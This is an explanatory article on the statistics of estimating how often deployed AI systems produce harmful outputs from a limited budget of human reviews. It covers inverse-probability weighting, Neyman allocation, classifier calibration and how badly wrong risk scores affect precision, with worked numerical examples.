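# Estimating the rate of harmful AI outputs from a limited number of human reviews: Neyman allocation and defensive mixture sampling

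## What is being estimated, and why is a random sample not enough?

Companies that run AI systems such as chatbots want to know how often those systems produce harmful outputs. An output is one response or action of a deployed system. A large system produces millions of outputs a week and people can read only a few thousand, so the company has to estimate the frequency from a sample. It can also run a classifier, a second model that gives every output a risk score for how likely it is to be harmful. The company can use these scores to send reviewers more of the outputs that are likely to be harmful, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

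Two statistical methods can help do this well. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, divides the reviews among groups of outputs with similar scores to minimize the estimate's error. A defensive mixture draws a fixed part of the sample at random from all outputs and the rest by score, which keeps the error bounded even when the scores are bad. Both methods need a definition of what they estimate and a way to weight a sample that over-represents some outputs.

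### The harm rate

Fix a period, say one week, and a written policy on which outputs count as harmful. The system's log for that week is a finite list of N outputs. Let yᵢ be 1 if output i is harmful under the policy and 0 if it is not. The harm rate is the share of ones:

H = (1/N) Σ yᵢ

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2021) used the same definition at Facebook and called it prevalence. H describes a fixed list of logged outputs, so anyone who read the whole list without mistakes would know H exactly. H depends on what users ask as well as on the model, so the same model can have a higher harm rate in a week when more people request dangerous things. Outputs that never reach the log are not counted.

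The rate for a given week depends on whether we count users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the shares are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures measure signs of distress in messages rather than harmful outputs, but the rate of harmful outputs also depends on the unit. If each output independently had a 0.1% chance of being harmful, nearly 5% of users who receive fifty outputs a week would see at least one harmful output. That share would be far lower if the harmful outputs were clustered in a few conversations, so no fixed factor converts the rate per output into the rate per user.

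Published rates therefore need a stated unit. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counted conversations and found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) counted single responses in ChatGPT traffic, using a language model to label them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it reports 110.2 responses with disallowed sexual content per 100,000, and 3.7 with disallowed self-harm content.

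Outputs that circulate in public raise a further choice, whether to count each item once or once per view. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest runs daily. It weights each item by its number of views Cᵢ:

H (by views) = Σ Cᵢyᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

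Suppose 999 harmless posts get one view each and one violating post gets 999 views. The violation rate is 0.1% by post and 50% by view. An output in a private chat normally has one reader, so the two rates are nearly equal and counting each output once is enough.

The harm rate also differs from the chance that a model answers a given prompt harmfully, which researchers study by generating new outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They got a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single try, but to 74% within 10,000 tries each.

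### Sampling probabilities and weights

The share of reviewed outputs that are harmful estimates H directly in a uniform random sample, but not when scores influence which outputs are selected. To correct for this, we multiply each label by an inverse-probability weight, which is one divided by the output's sampling probability. The sampling probability is the known chance that the design selects that output for review. For example, an output with a sampling probability of 1/100 represents 100 outputs, so its label counts 100 times.

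Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general form in 1952. If output i has probability πᵢ of entering the sample, the estimate is

Ĥ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the sample.

Output i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and contributes yᵢ/πᵢ when it does, so on average it contributes yᵢ. The average of Ĥ over all the samples the design could produce is therefore H, which means that Ĥ is unbiased. This is true no matter how poor the scores are, as long as the πᵢ are correct and every output that might be harmful has some chance of selection.

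An older estimator, which Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published in 1943, suits a design of n separate draws in which the same output may come up twice. With probability pᵢ of landing on output i at each draw,

Ĥ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ/(N pᵢ), summed over the draws.

When the sample is a tiny part of the log, repeats are rare, so the two estimators nearly agree. Importance sampling, a standard tool of computer simulation, also draws from a convenient distribution in place of the target one and reweights the draws. Datta and Polson (2026) set out the correspondence in *Inverse Probability Weighting*.

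Unbiasedness concerns the average over many possible samples, and a provider gets one sample a week. How far a single estimate tends to stray is a matter of its variance, the average squared distance between the estimate and its mean over repeated samples. The square root of the variance is the standard error. For the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator,

variance = (1/n) [ (1/N²) Σ yᵢ/pᵢ − H² ], summed over the whole log.

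Only harmful outputs contribute to the sum, and a harmful output with a small pᵢ contributes a great deal. A log of five outputs is enough to see the effect. Exactly one of the five is harmful, so H is 20%. The classifier gives A and B high scores, and the design makes one draw with these probabilities:

| Output | Draw probability | Weight | Estimate of H if the draw finds the harm here |
|---|---|---|---|
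| A | 0.4 | 2.5 | 50% |
| B | 0.3 | 3.3 | 67% |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 200% |
| D | 0.1 | 10 | 200% |
| E | 0.1 | 10 | 200% |

If the harmful output is A, four draws in ten give an estimate of 50% and the rest give zero, so the average is 20%, the true rate. If the harmful output is D, which the classifier missed, one draw in ten gives an impossible estimate of 200% and the rest give zero, so the average is still 20%. The standard error is about 24 percentage points in the first case and 60 in the second. A uniform draw, which picks each output with probability 0.2, has a standard error of 40 points in both cases. Using the classifier's scores therefore makes the estimate more precise here when the scores are good and less precise when they are bad, but the average is correct either way. Averaging over n draws divides each of these standard errors by the square root of n.

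Dobi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 300,000 items. When they degraded the risk score, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, but the confidence intervals became 27% to 63% wider.

An estimator can be unbiased and still useless. Datta and Polson retell a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu about a circus owner who wants the total weight of 50 elephants and plans to weigh only Sambo, a typical one. A statistician insists on a random choice, giving Sambo a probability of 99/100 and splitting the remaining 1/100 equally among the other 49. If Sambo is chosen, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's weight is Sambo's weight times 100/99, or about the weight of one elephant. If the giant Jumbo is chosen, the estimate is Jumbo's weight times 4,900. A variant due to Jaroslav Hájek divides the Horvitz–Thompson estimate by the sum of the sample's inverse-probability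 weights and multiplies by 50, the size of the herd. This introduces a slight bias but avoids the absurd estimates, because the result is always 50 times the weight of the chosen elephant.

### Good ranking is not calibration

A score ranks well if harmful outputs tend to receive higher scores than harmless ones. It is calibrated if it matches how often outputs with that score are harmful, so one in five outputs with a score of 0.2 is harmful. Halving every calibrated score keeps the outputs in the same order but makes the scores too low to be calibrated.

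If scores were calibrated on the week's own traffic, their average would equal the harm rate, and a provider would need no reviews. But when harms are rare, a small calibration error can badly distort the estimate. In a log of a million outputs, scores that average 0.1 percentage points too high inflate the estimate by 1,000 harms. Torabi and colleagues make the same point about Facebook's classifiers, whose uncalibrated scores were good enough for removing obvious violations but not for estimating the rate of violations in the remaining content.

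Current classifiers are not yet calibrated well enough for this. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that screen prompts and responses for safety. Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe examples best, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 94.06 out of 100, against 92.66 for the paper's own LLaDA-Guard. But Qwen3Guard's calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was 0.1384, against 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard. Even LLaDA-Guard assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common when it turns its evidence into a probability, so a score of 0.9 means the text is nine times as likely under the unsafe label as under the safe one. When only about 0.14% of outputs are harmful, Bayes' rule turns the same evidence into a probability of roughly 1.3%.

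*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, found calibration errors from 0.127 to 0.368. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest error, was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items (0.030) but very poorly calibrated on harmless ones (0.730), which make up nearly all live traffic. The model with the lowest error, OLMo-2-7B, also had the highest miss rate, so a single calibration figure is a poor guide to which classifier to trust. Choosing what to review demands less of a score, because a good ranking can already reduce the number of reviews needed, and the weights correct for the uneven sampling.

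### A million outputs and 2,000 reviews

A hypothetical provider's system produces 1,000,000 outputs a week, and its staff can label 2,000 of them (the review budget, n). The provider sorts the outputs by risk score into three groups, called score bands. The table shows the true state of the log, which the provider does not know, and what the provider would find on average in a uniform random sample.

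| Score band | Outputs | Harm rate | Harmful outputs | Reviews in a random sample | Harms found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950,000 | 0.02% | 190 | 1,900 | 0.38 |
| Middle | 45,000 | 0.5% | 225 | 90 | 0.45 |
| High | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 10 | 2.00 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.1415% | 1,415 | 2,000 | 2.83 |

The overall harm rate of 0.1415% is of the same order of magnitude as the rate Williams and colleagues report for sexual content. A random sample contains about three harms on average. The estimate's standard error is √(H(1 − H)/n), or 0.084 percentage points, which is 59% of the rate. Each harm found adds 0.05 percentage points to the estimate, so the provider can report only 0%, 0.05%, 0.10% and so on. In about 6% of weeks the sample contains no harms, and in about 16% it contains five or more, which gives an estimate of at least 0.25%.

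Such an estimate is of little use for tracking trends. If the true rate doubled from one week to the next, the expected rise in the estimate would be about one standard error of the difference between the two weekly estimates, and chance alone often produces a change that large. To reduce the standard error to a tenth of the harm rate, the staff would have to read about 70,000 outputs a week, 35 times their budget.

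Random sampling works even less well for rarer harms. At the self-harm rate in Williams and colleagues' data, 2,000 random reviews would turn up one case about every three months. OpenAI calculates on its alignment blog that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case when the true rate is about 0.003%. For a sample of 2,000 to have the same chance, the rate would have to be about 0.15%. Torabi and colleagues worked with policies that one item in 10,000 to 100,000 violated, and on many days their reviewers found no violations.

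The table also shows that 95% of the reviews go to the low band, where reviewers find 0.38 harms on average. Only ten reviews go to the high band, which contains 71% of the harm.

### Flagged outputs and user reports

Reviewing only the outputs the classifier flags cannot measure the overall harm rate. If the staff used all 2,000 reviews on the high band, they would find about 400 harmful outputs, which is useful for fixing problems. But that 20% share is 141 times the overall harm rate. Scaling it to the size of the band gives 1,000 harmful outputs, or 0.1% of the log, and omits the 415 in the other two bands. The reviews contain no information about how many were missed, and weighting cannot correct for them because those outputs have zero probability of being sampled. If the harm rate in the low band tripled to 0.06%, the overall rate would rise by more than a quarter, to 0.1795%, but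 the reviewers of flagged outputs would see no change.

Tests built from past failures have the same defect. OpenAI keeps sets of prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of these prompts, about sixty times its rate in live traffic. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, it had no failures on the selected prompts but 11.4 per 100,000 responses in live traffic. The selected prompts were also unreliable for tracking changes between models. In the 13 cases where a live rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, they showed the right direction in seven, while regenerating responses to a uniform sample of real conversations showed it in 12.

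User reports cost nothing to collect, but their number depends on both how much harm occurs and how willing people are to report it. If users report one harmful output in twenty, there would be about 71 reports in the invented week. If that number doubled the following week, the cause could be twice as much harm or a more prominent report button. Dobi and colleagues add that some people go looking for violating content and so do not report it, and that across Pinterest's policies confirmed reports correlate only weakly with the measured rate.

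Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up more often than the baseline. For harms that users welcome at the time, the harm rate can therefore rise without an increase in complaints.

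## How does Neyman allocation divide the reviews?

Uniform random sampling puts nearly all the reviews where harm is rarest, and reviewing only flagged outputs leaves most of the log unexamined. A provider can avoid both problems by taking a random sample within every score band. Survey statisticians call this stratified sampling and call the bands strata. Neyman allocation determines how many reviews each band gets.

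### The rule and its proof

Let Wₖ be the share of all outputs that fall in band k, Hₖ the band's harm rate and nₖ the number of reviews it gets. If reviewers find a harmful share Ĥₖ among those reviews, the estimate for the whole log is

Ĥ = Σ WₖĤₖ, summed over the bands.

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate in another form. If band k holds Nₖ outputs, each has a sampling probability of nₖ/Nₖ, so each label from the band counts Nₖ/nₖ times.

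The bands' samples are independent, so their variances add. As Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, shows,

variance = Σ Wₖ²Sₖ²/nₖ

where Sₖ is the standard deviation of the labels in band k. (This leaves out a correction that matters only when reviewers read a large part of a band.) If all the outputs in a band are harmless, or all are harmful, Sₖ is zero and one review is enough to learn the band's harm rate. The more mixed the labels, the more reviews the band needs.

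Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, showed that the variance is lowest when each band's reviews are proportional to its size times its standard deviation:

nₖ = n × WₖSₖ/A, where A = Σ WₖSₖ.

The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow had published the same rule in 1923. Donovan Thompson, who co-developed the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, pointed this out to Neyman, who acknowledged it in a 1952 note and apologized for the oversight. *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* (Fienberg and Tanur, 1996) reprints the note.

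Neyman's proof rearranges the variance so that the effect of the division stands alone. In the notation used here, and without the correction for large samples, it becomes

Σ Wₖ²Sₖ²/nₖ = A²/n + Σ nₖ(WₖSₖ/nₖ − A/n)².

Multiplying out the square confirms that the two sides are equal. The term A²/n is the same however the provider divides the reviews. The last sum depends on the division, but as a sum of squares it cannot be negative. It is zero when WₖSₖ/nₖ is equal in every band, which is Neyman's rule, and the variance is then at its minimum, A²/n.

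The square of the ratio WₖSₖ/nₖ is roughly how much one more review in band k would reduce the variance. If the ratio is higher in one band than in another, moving a review to the band with the higher ratio improves the estimate. Neyman allocation makes the ratio equal in all bands, so no such move would help.

### The square root of the risk

Labels here are either 0 or 1, and the standard deviation of such labels depends only on how many are ones:

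Sₖ = √(Hₖ(1 − Hₖ)).

When harm is rare, 1 − Hₖ is close to one, so Sₖ is close to √Hₖ. The share of a band that reviewers should read is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of its harm rate. If one band's harm rate is 100 times another's, reviewers should read about ten times as large a share of the first band.

For the log of a million outputs and the budget of 2,000 reviews, the calculation runs as follows.

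| Score band | Share of outputs (W) | Harm rate | Standard deviation (S) | W × S | Reviews | Outputs per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.950 | 0.02% | 0.0141 | 0.01343 | 1,444 | 658 |
| Middle | 0.045 | 0.5% | 0.0705 | 0.00317 | 341 | 132 |
| High | 0.005 | 20% | 0.4000 | 0.00200 | 215 | 23 |
| All | 1.000 | 0.1415% | | 0.01861 | 2,000 | |

The variance is 0.01861² divided by 2,000, which gives a standard error of 0.042 percentage points, half the 0.084 points of a uniform random sample. A random sample would need about 8,200 reviews to be as precise. To bring the standard error down to a tenth of the harm rate, the provider would still need about 17,000 reviews a week, more than eight times the budget, compared with 70,000 for a random sample.

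These figures are for a provider that knows each band's harm rate when it divides the reviews. In practice, the provider has to guess the rates from the risk scores or a pilot sample, and Neyman warned that a wrong guess can make the final estimate less precise than dividing the reviews in proportion to band size would.

### Why most reviews go to the band that looks safest

The low band gets 72% of the reviews, although only one in 5,000 of its outputs is harmful. Reviewers should find about 0.3 harmful outputs there on average, compared with 43 in the high band.

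The low band gets almost seven times as many reviews as the high band because it has 190 times as many outputs. An output in the high band is 1,000 times as likely to be harmful as one in the low band, but under Neyman allocation it is only about 28 times as likely to be reviewed.

Those reviews are needed because the low band is the main source of uncertainty. It contains 190 harmful outputs, 13% of the total, but the sample will usually include none of them. When reviewers find one, it stands for 658 outputs and raises the estimate by 0.066 percentage points, nearly half the true rate. Even with 1,444 reviews, the low band accounts for 72% of the remaining variance. If the provider cut its share to 500 reviews, the low band alone would produce a standard error of 0.060 points, which more reviews in other bands could not reduce.

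Compared with dividing the reviews in proportion to band size, Neyman allocation gives the low band 456 fewer reviews, a reduction of about a quarter. This increases the low band's contribution to the variance by about a third. The high band goes from 10 reviews to 215, which cuts its contribution by 95%. Because the high band had contributed two thirds of the total variance, the total falls substantially.

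Other ways of dividing the reviews do worse:

| Division of the 2,000 reviews | Low | Middle | High | Expected harms found | Standard error (points) | Variance relative to a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By band size | 1,900 | 90 | 10 | 2.8 | 0.078 | 86% |
| Equally | 667 | 667 | 666 | 137 | 0.054 | 41% |
| By expected number of harmful outputs | 269 | 318 | 1,413 | 284 | 0.084 | 100% |
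| Neyman allocation | 1,444 | 341 | 215 | 45 | 0.042 | 25% |

Dividing the reviews in proportion to the expected number of harmful outputs in each band gives an estimate no more precise than a uniform random sample would, even though it finds 100 times as many harmful outputs in this example. If nₖ is proportional to WₖHₖ, the variance formula simplifies to H(1 − H)/n, the variance of a uniform random sample, whatever the bands and their harm rates. A provider that wants to find and fix as many harmful outputs as possible should therefore divide its reviews differently from one that wants to measure the harm rate.

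Neyman faced a similar question in a survey of Poland's working class. In some districts 60% of the people might be workers and in others 5%, so it seemed unreasonable to sample both at the same rate. Neyman generally advised against leaving out the districts with few workers, because together they might contain as many workers as the other districts, and those workers' families might live quite differently. Leaving out the low band carries the same risk, since the harms a classifier misses may differ in kind from those it catches.

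A provider does not need to follow the rule exactly. The extra variance from a different division is a sum of squares, so small departures from the optimum add very little. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, published by Statistics Canada, studies designs between division by band size and Neyman allocation, and proves that the variance changes little near the best of these designs. In the example, a division halfway between band size and Neyman allocation gives the bands about 1,672, 216 and 112 reviews, and its variance is only 10% above the minimum.

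### When some reviews cost more

Reviews do not all take the same time. A reviewer may dismiss a harmless recipe in seconds but need an expert's help to judge an answer about chemistry. If a review in band k costs cₖ, Cochran shows that the best division is

nₖ proportional to WₖSₖ/√cₖ.

The same division minimizes the variance for a fixed cost and the cost for a fixed variance. Cochran's proof, which he takes from Alan Stuart, multiplies the variance by the total cost of the reviews. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at least (Σ WₖSₖ√cₖ)², and the division reaches that minimum. The formula is now a standard option in survey software, including SAS's SURVEYSELECT procedure.

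Suppose that a review in the high band takes four times as long as one elsewhere, and that the staff have time for 2,000 ordinary reviews. The best division is then 1,304 reviews in the low band, 308 in the middle band and 97 in the high band, which gives a standard error of 0.046 points. Other things equal, the number of reviews in a band should be inversely proportional to the square root of the time each one takes, so quadrupling the time halves the high band's reviews relative to the other bands. If the provider kept the original proportions, the staff would have time for 1,512 reviews in total, and the variance would be 8% higher.

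### The connection to importance sampling

With score bands, every output in a band has the same chance of review. A provider could instead give each output its own draw probability pᵢ, as in importance sampling, and use the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator.

If the provider knew exactly which outputs were harmful, it could draw only from those 1,415 outputs, each with probability 1/1,415. Every draw would then contribute 1/(N pᵢ) = 1,415/1,000,000 to the average, which is exactly the harm rate. Every sample would give this same correct answer, so the variance would be zero. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) credits the general result to Herman Kahn and Andrew Marshall, who published it in 1953.

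Nobody can use this design, because calculating the weights requires the number of harmful outputs, which the provider is trying to find out. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (Owen, 2025) treats it as a guide for choosing better designs. The variance falls as the draw probabilities get closer to being proportional to the quantity being summed.

When a provider has risk scores, the best probability of drawing an output for review is proportional to the square root of its risk, rather than to the risk itself. This is because a score gives only the probability that an output is harmful, while the output itself is either harmful or not. Chen and Choe (2017) worked out the best design for this kind of uncertainty in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*. They applied it to the reliability of wind turbines, where a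 simulation can end in failure on one run and not on the next under the same conditions.

This is because of the weights. If draws are proportional to risk, a harmful output with a score of 0.0002 has 1,000 times the weight of one with a score of 0.2. Such low-scoring outputs are rarely sampled, but each one that is sampled changes the estimate greatly. With square-root probabilities, the low-scoring output has only about 32 times the weight of the higher-scoring one, and it is sampled more often.

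If the scores rᵢ are calibrated, the variance of the best design is

(1/n)[(average of √rᵢ)² − H²].

In the example, if every output's score equals its band's harm rate, about 1,425 draws come from the low band, 338 from the middle band and 237 from the high band. The standard error is again 0.042 points, although the variance is about 2% higher than under Neyman allocation because the number of draws from each band now varies by chance.

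Under this formula, the more sharply a classifier's calibrated scores separate harmful outputs from harmless ones, the lower the variance. If the classifier gives every output the same score, the average of √rᵢ is √H and the variance is H(1 − H)/n, the same as for a uniform random sample. If every score is correctly 0 or 1, the average of √rᵢ is H and the variance is zero. Real classifiers fall between these extremes.

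Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* derives the same square root from a different problem. Airport screeners are looking for one dangerous person among N travelers. They have an estimate of each traveler's risk, but they choose people at random at each checkpoint and may pick the same person twice. If they choose travelers with probability proportional to risk, they need N checks on average, as many as if they ignored the estimates, because they keep checking the same high-risk innocent people. The average is lowest when they choose travelers with probability proportional to the square root of risk.

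The zero-variance design works only with the plain weighted estimate. Owen explains that Hájek's variant, which divides by the sum of the sample's weights, has some variance under any design. Its best draw probabilities are proportional to the distance between each label and the harm rate. For 0-or-1 labels, that puts half the draws on harmful outputs and half on harmless ones. Hesterberg recommends the plain estimate for small probabilities, where it works well because the weights of harmless outputs don't affect it.

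### A test on language models

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies Neyman's rule to estimating how often a language model answers benchmark questions wrongly. The rule requires the standard deviation of the errors in each group of questions, which nobody knows before labeling the answers. Liu and colleagues instead used a measure of how uncertain a smaller or weaker model is.

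The smaller model answers every question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group. The method sorts the rest into four groups of equal size by semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over different meanings. For each group, it then calculates q, the average share of answers that match the most common one. The number of labels a group gets is proportional to its size times √(q(1 − q)) + 0.75. The method picks questions at random within each group, so the estimate is unbiased even if the smaller model is a poor guide.

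Liu and colleagues compared this with uniform sampling on four benchmarks of academic knowledge, science and image understanding, repeating each experiment 3,000 times. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than under uniform sampling. On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision. On MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 exam questions, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 under uniform sampling.

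They also ran the ideal version of Neyman allocation, using the true standard deviations, which they could calculate because the benchmarks come with answers. For one pair of models on MMLU-Redux, they averaged the results over budgets from 50 to 800 labels:

| Division of labels among the same five groups | Mean squared error relative to uniform sampling |
|---|---|
| By group size | 91.4% |
| Equally | 90.9% |
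| Liu and colleagues' method | 83.7% |
| Ideal Neyman allocation | 82.8% |

The method came within one percentage point of the ideal. With 3,000 repetitions, each result at a single budget is uncertain by about three points, so the true gap could be somewhat larger. At 100 labels the method appeared to beat the ideal, 80.7% to 85.7%, probably because of noise.

The gap is small partly because even the ideal division removed only 17% of the error, compared with 75% in the harm example. Neyman's rule helps most when standard deviations differ greatly between groups. If a model gets 10% of the questions wrong in one group and 50% in another, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5. In the harm example, they range from 0.014 in the low band to 0.4 in the high band.

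The added 0.75 would also be far too large for rare harms. Since √(q(1 − q)) is never more than 0.5, adding 0.75 means the method can sample one group at most 1.67 times as densely as another. The reviews are therefore divided roughly by group size, which suits these benchmarks. But if the provider in the example added 0.75 to each band's true standard deviation, the high band would get 15 reviews instead of 215. The variance would be 66% of a random sample's, compared with 25% under Neyman allocation.

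The results therefore support using an easily obtained substitute for the unknown standard deviations, but the experiments did not test it on rare harms. The human labels also involved no judgment, since every question had a known answer. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) considers a related design that also uses a model's ratings to correct the estimate. Human reviews then go mainly where the model predicts people's ratings poorly, which reduces the number of reviews needed by up to 12.9%.

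Liu and colleagues also tried giving each question its own sampling probability, based on the smaller model's uncertainty, and weighting the results to correct for the unequal probabilities. They tested two measures of uncertainty, and neither beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks. The smaller model was sometimes confident about questions that were difficult for the larger model. Those questions had low probabilities and therefore large weights, so the few that were sampled dominated the estimate.

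## What goes wrong when the risk scores are wrong?

Neyman allocation depends on each band's standard deviation, which a provider guesses from risk scores that can be badly wrong. The weighted estimate is still unbiased as long as every band gets at least one review.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this on language models that answer exam questions and state how confident they are. The stated confidence was poorly calibrated. On a set of questions with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, one by almost 60 percentage points. Choi and colleagues sorted answers into bands by confidence, sampled at random within each band, and repeated this 5,000 times. Their estimates of the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on text questions had almost no bias, but the precision depended on how they divided the labels among the bands.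 With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every band got the same number and 2.46 points when larger bands got more.

Wrong scores can therefore ruin an estimate only through its variance, and some errors inflate the variance far more than others.

### Errors that cost little

Suppose the provider uses the scores to guess each band's standard deviation and applies Neyman's rule to the guesses. If the guess for band k is Gₖ and the true value is Sₖ, the variance becomes

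variance = (1/n) × (Σ WₖGₖ) × (Σ WₖSₖ²/Gₖ).

The variance depends only on the ratios between the guesses. If every guess is too high by the same factor, the first sum grows by that factor and the second shrinks by it, so the variance does not change. The table applies the formula to the log of a million outputs, with 2,000 reviews.

| Error in the scores | Low | Middle | High | Variance relative to a random sample |
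|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,444 | 341 | 215 | 25% |
| Every score is half what it should be | 1,434 | 339 | 227 | 25% |
| The middle band's scores imply a harm rate of 50% instead of 0.5% | 708 | 1,186 | 106 | 43% |
| The scores have nothing to do with harm | 1,444 | 341 | 215 | 126% |

Halving every score moves only about a dozen reviews, because the implied standard deviations shrink by nearly the same factor in every band.

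Overrating harmless outputs wastes reviews. In the third row, the classifier exaggerates the risk of 45,000 outputs a hundredfold, so more than half the reviews go to them. The low band then gets about half the reviews it should, which doubles its contribution to the variance. The estimate is still much more precise than one from a random sample.

In the last row the classifier is useless, and all three bands have the same harm rate of 0.1415%. The provider still reviews the high band much more densely than the low band, so the estimate has 26% more variance than it would with a random sample. That is a modest increase, given that the scores contain no information. The variance gets much worse only when a classifier confidently rates harmful outputs as safe.

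### A blind spot in the low band

The guess Gₖ is in the denominator of the second sum, so the variance grows without limit as Gₖ approaches zero in a band that contains harmful outputs.

Suppose users find a new way to phrase harmful requests, and the classifier does not recognize the answers as harmful. The low band's true harm rate is now 0.1% instead of 0.02%, so the band contains 950 harmful outputs and the overall rate is 0.2175%. The next table shows what Neyman allocation does for different scores in the low band when the scores in the other two bands are correct.

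| Low band's harm rate according to the scores | Reviews in the low band | Chance that they find no harm | Rise in the estimate from one find (points) | Variance as a multiple of a random sample's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (correct) | 1,706 | 18% | 0.056 | 0.57 |
| 0.02% | 1,444 | 24% | 0.066 | 0.62 |
| 0.001% | 735 | 48% | 0.13 | 1.15 |
| 0.0001% | 310 | 73% | 0.31 | 2.7 |
| 0.000001% | 36 | 96% | 2.6 | 23 |

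If the scores understate the low band's risk fivefold, the estimate loses almost no precision. Neyman allocation does worse than a random sample only when they understate it by more than about sixtyfold. Beyond that point the variance rises quickly, and when the scores imply a harm rate of one in 100 million, it is 23 times that of a random sample. The provider would then need about 46,000 reviews a week to match the precision of 2,000 random ones.

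In that last case, 95% of the log gets 36 reviews. In about 96% of weeks, the reviewers find no harm there, so the estimate includes only the harm in the middle and high bands, which is about 0.12%. The estimate varies little between those weeks because these two bands get nearly 2,000 reviews in total. An interval calculated from those reviews would be very narrow and would miss the true rate of 0.2175%. The provider would also have got 0.12% before the new kind of harm appeared, so it couldn't tell from the estimate that anything had changed.

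About once every 28 weeks, a reviewer finds a harmful output in the low band. That output represents more than 26,000 others, so it adds 2.6 percentage points to that week's estimate, raising it to about 2.8%, thirteen times the true rate. The average over many weeks is correct, but no single week's estimate is close to the true rate.

The classic warning about such designs is the story of a circus owner's elephants in Basu (1971, *The Circus Example*). The owner plans to estimate the herd's weight as 50 times the weight of one elephant, Sambo. He has good reason to trust this plan, because three-year-old records show that Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer confirms that he still is. The plan would have come close to the herd's true weight, but *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) finds that the unbiased estimate is far from it in every sample that the statistician's design can produce.

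The circus design fails because the elephants' chances of selection are unrelated to their weights. The 49 other elephants make up about 98% of the herd's weight but share a 1% chance of selection. Similarly, in the blind-spot case, the low band contains 44% of the harm but gets 1.8% of the reviews.

Hájek's variant of the estimate, which divides by the sum of the weights, would give the circus owner a reasonable answer. Datta and Polson note that it tends to have the lower variance when items with large values have small chances of selection. It does not help a provider that samples within score bands. The weights of the 36 reviews in the low band always add up to 950,000, and those of the whole sample to a million, so dividing by their sum gives the same estimate as dividing by the known number of outputs.

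Score bands limit the damage from isolated errors, since every output in a band has the same chance of review whatever its own score. If the provider instead draws each output with probability proportional to the square root of its score, a few errors can greatly increase the variance. In the original log, with 1,415 harmful outputs, giving just six of them scores of one in 100 million raises the variance above that of a random sample. However, the provider would draw one of the six only about once in 300 years, which would add more than nine percentage points to that week's estimate. In every other week the estimate would be about 0.4% too low in relative terms, which is too little to matter. An enormous variance is a practical problem when it comes from a missed class of harm that makes up nearly half the total, but not when it comes from a handful of missed outputs.

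### Following the scores too closely

A provider can also create very small sampling probabilities itself, by leaning too hard on scores that are reasonably good. Dobi and colleagues tested this in their simulation of Pinterest's system. The system samples each item with a probability proportional to

views × (score^γ + ε).

The exponent γ controls how strongly the scores affect which items are sampled. At γ = 0 the scores have no effect, and Pinterest uses γ = 1 in production. The small constant ε keeps every item's probability above zero. In the simulation ε is one in a million, which is too small to limit the weights much.

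In the simulation, 0.5% of items violate the policy. Dobi and colleagues drew 500 samples of 10,000 items for each exponent and measured how much the estimates varied.

| Exponent | Violating share of the sample | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.85 times the width at exponent 1 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1 |
| 2 | not given | about 0.85 times |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 times |

Moving from 0 to 1 narrows the interval by 46%. At 4, a fifth of the sampled items violate the policy, but the interval is 2.9 times as wide as at 1 and more than 50% wider than with no scores, because a few low-scoring items with huge weights dominate every estimate. The estimates were also 7.5% too high on average. Dobi and colleagues attribute this to their ratio estimator, a relative of Hájek's, which is unstable when few items carry most of the weight.

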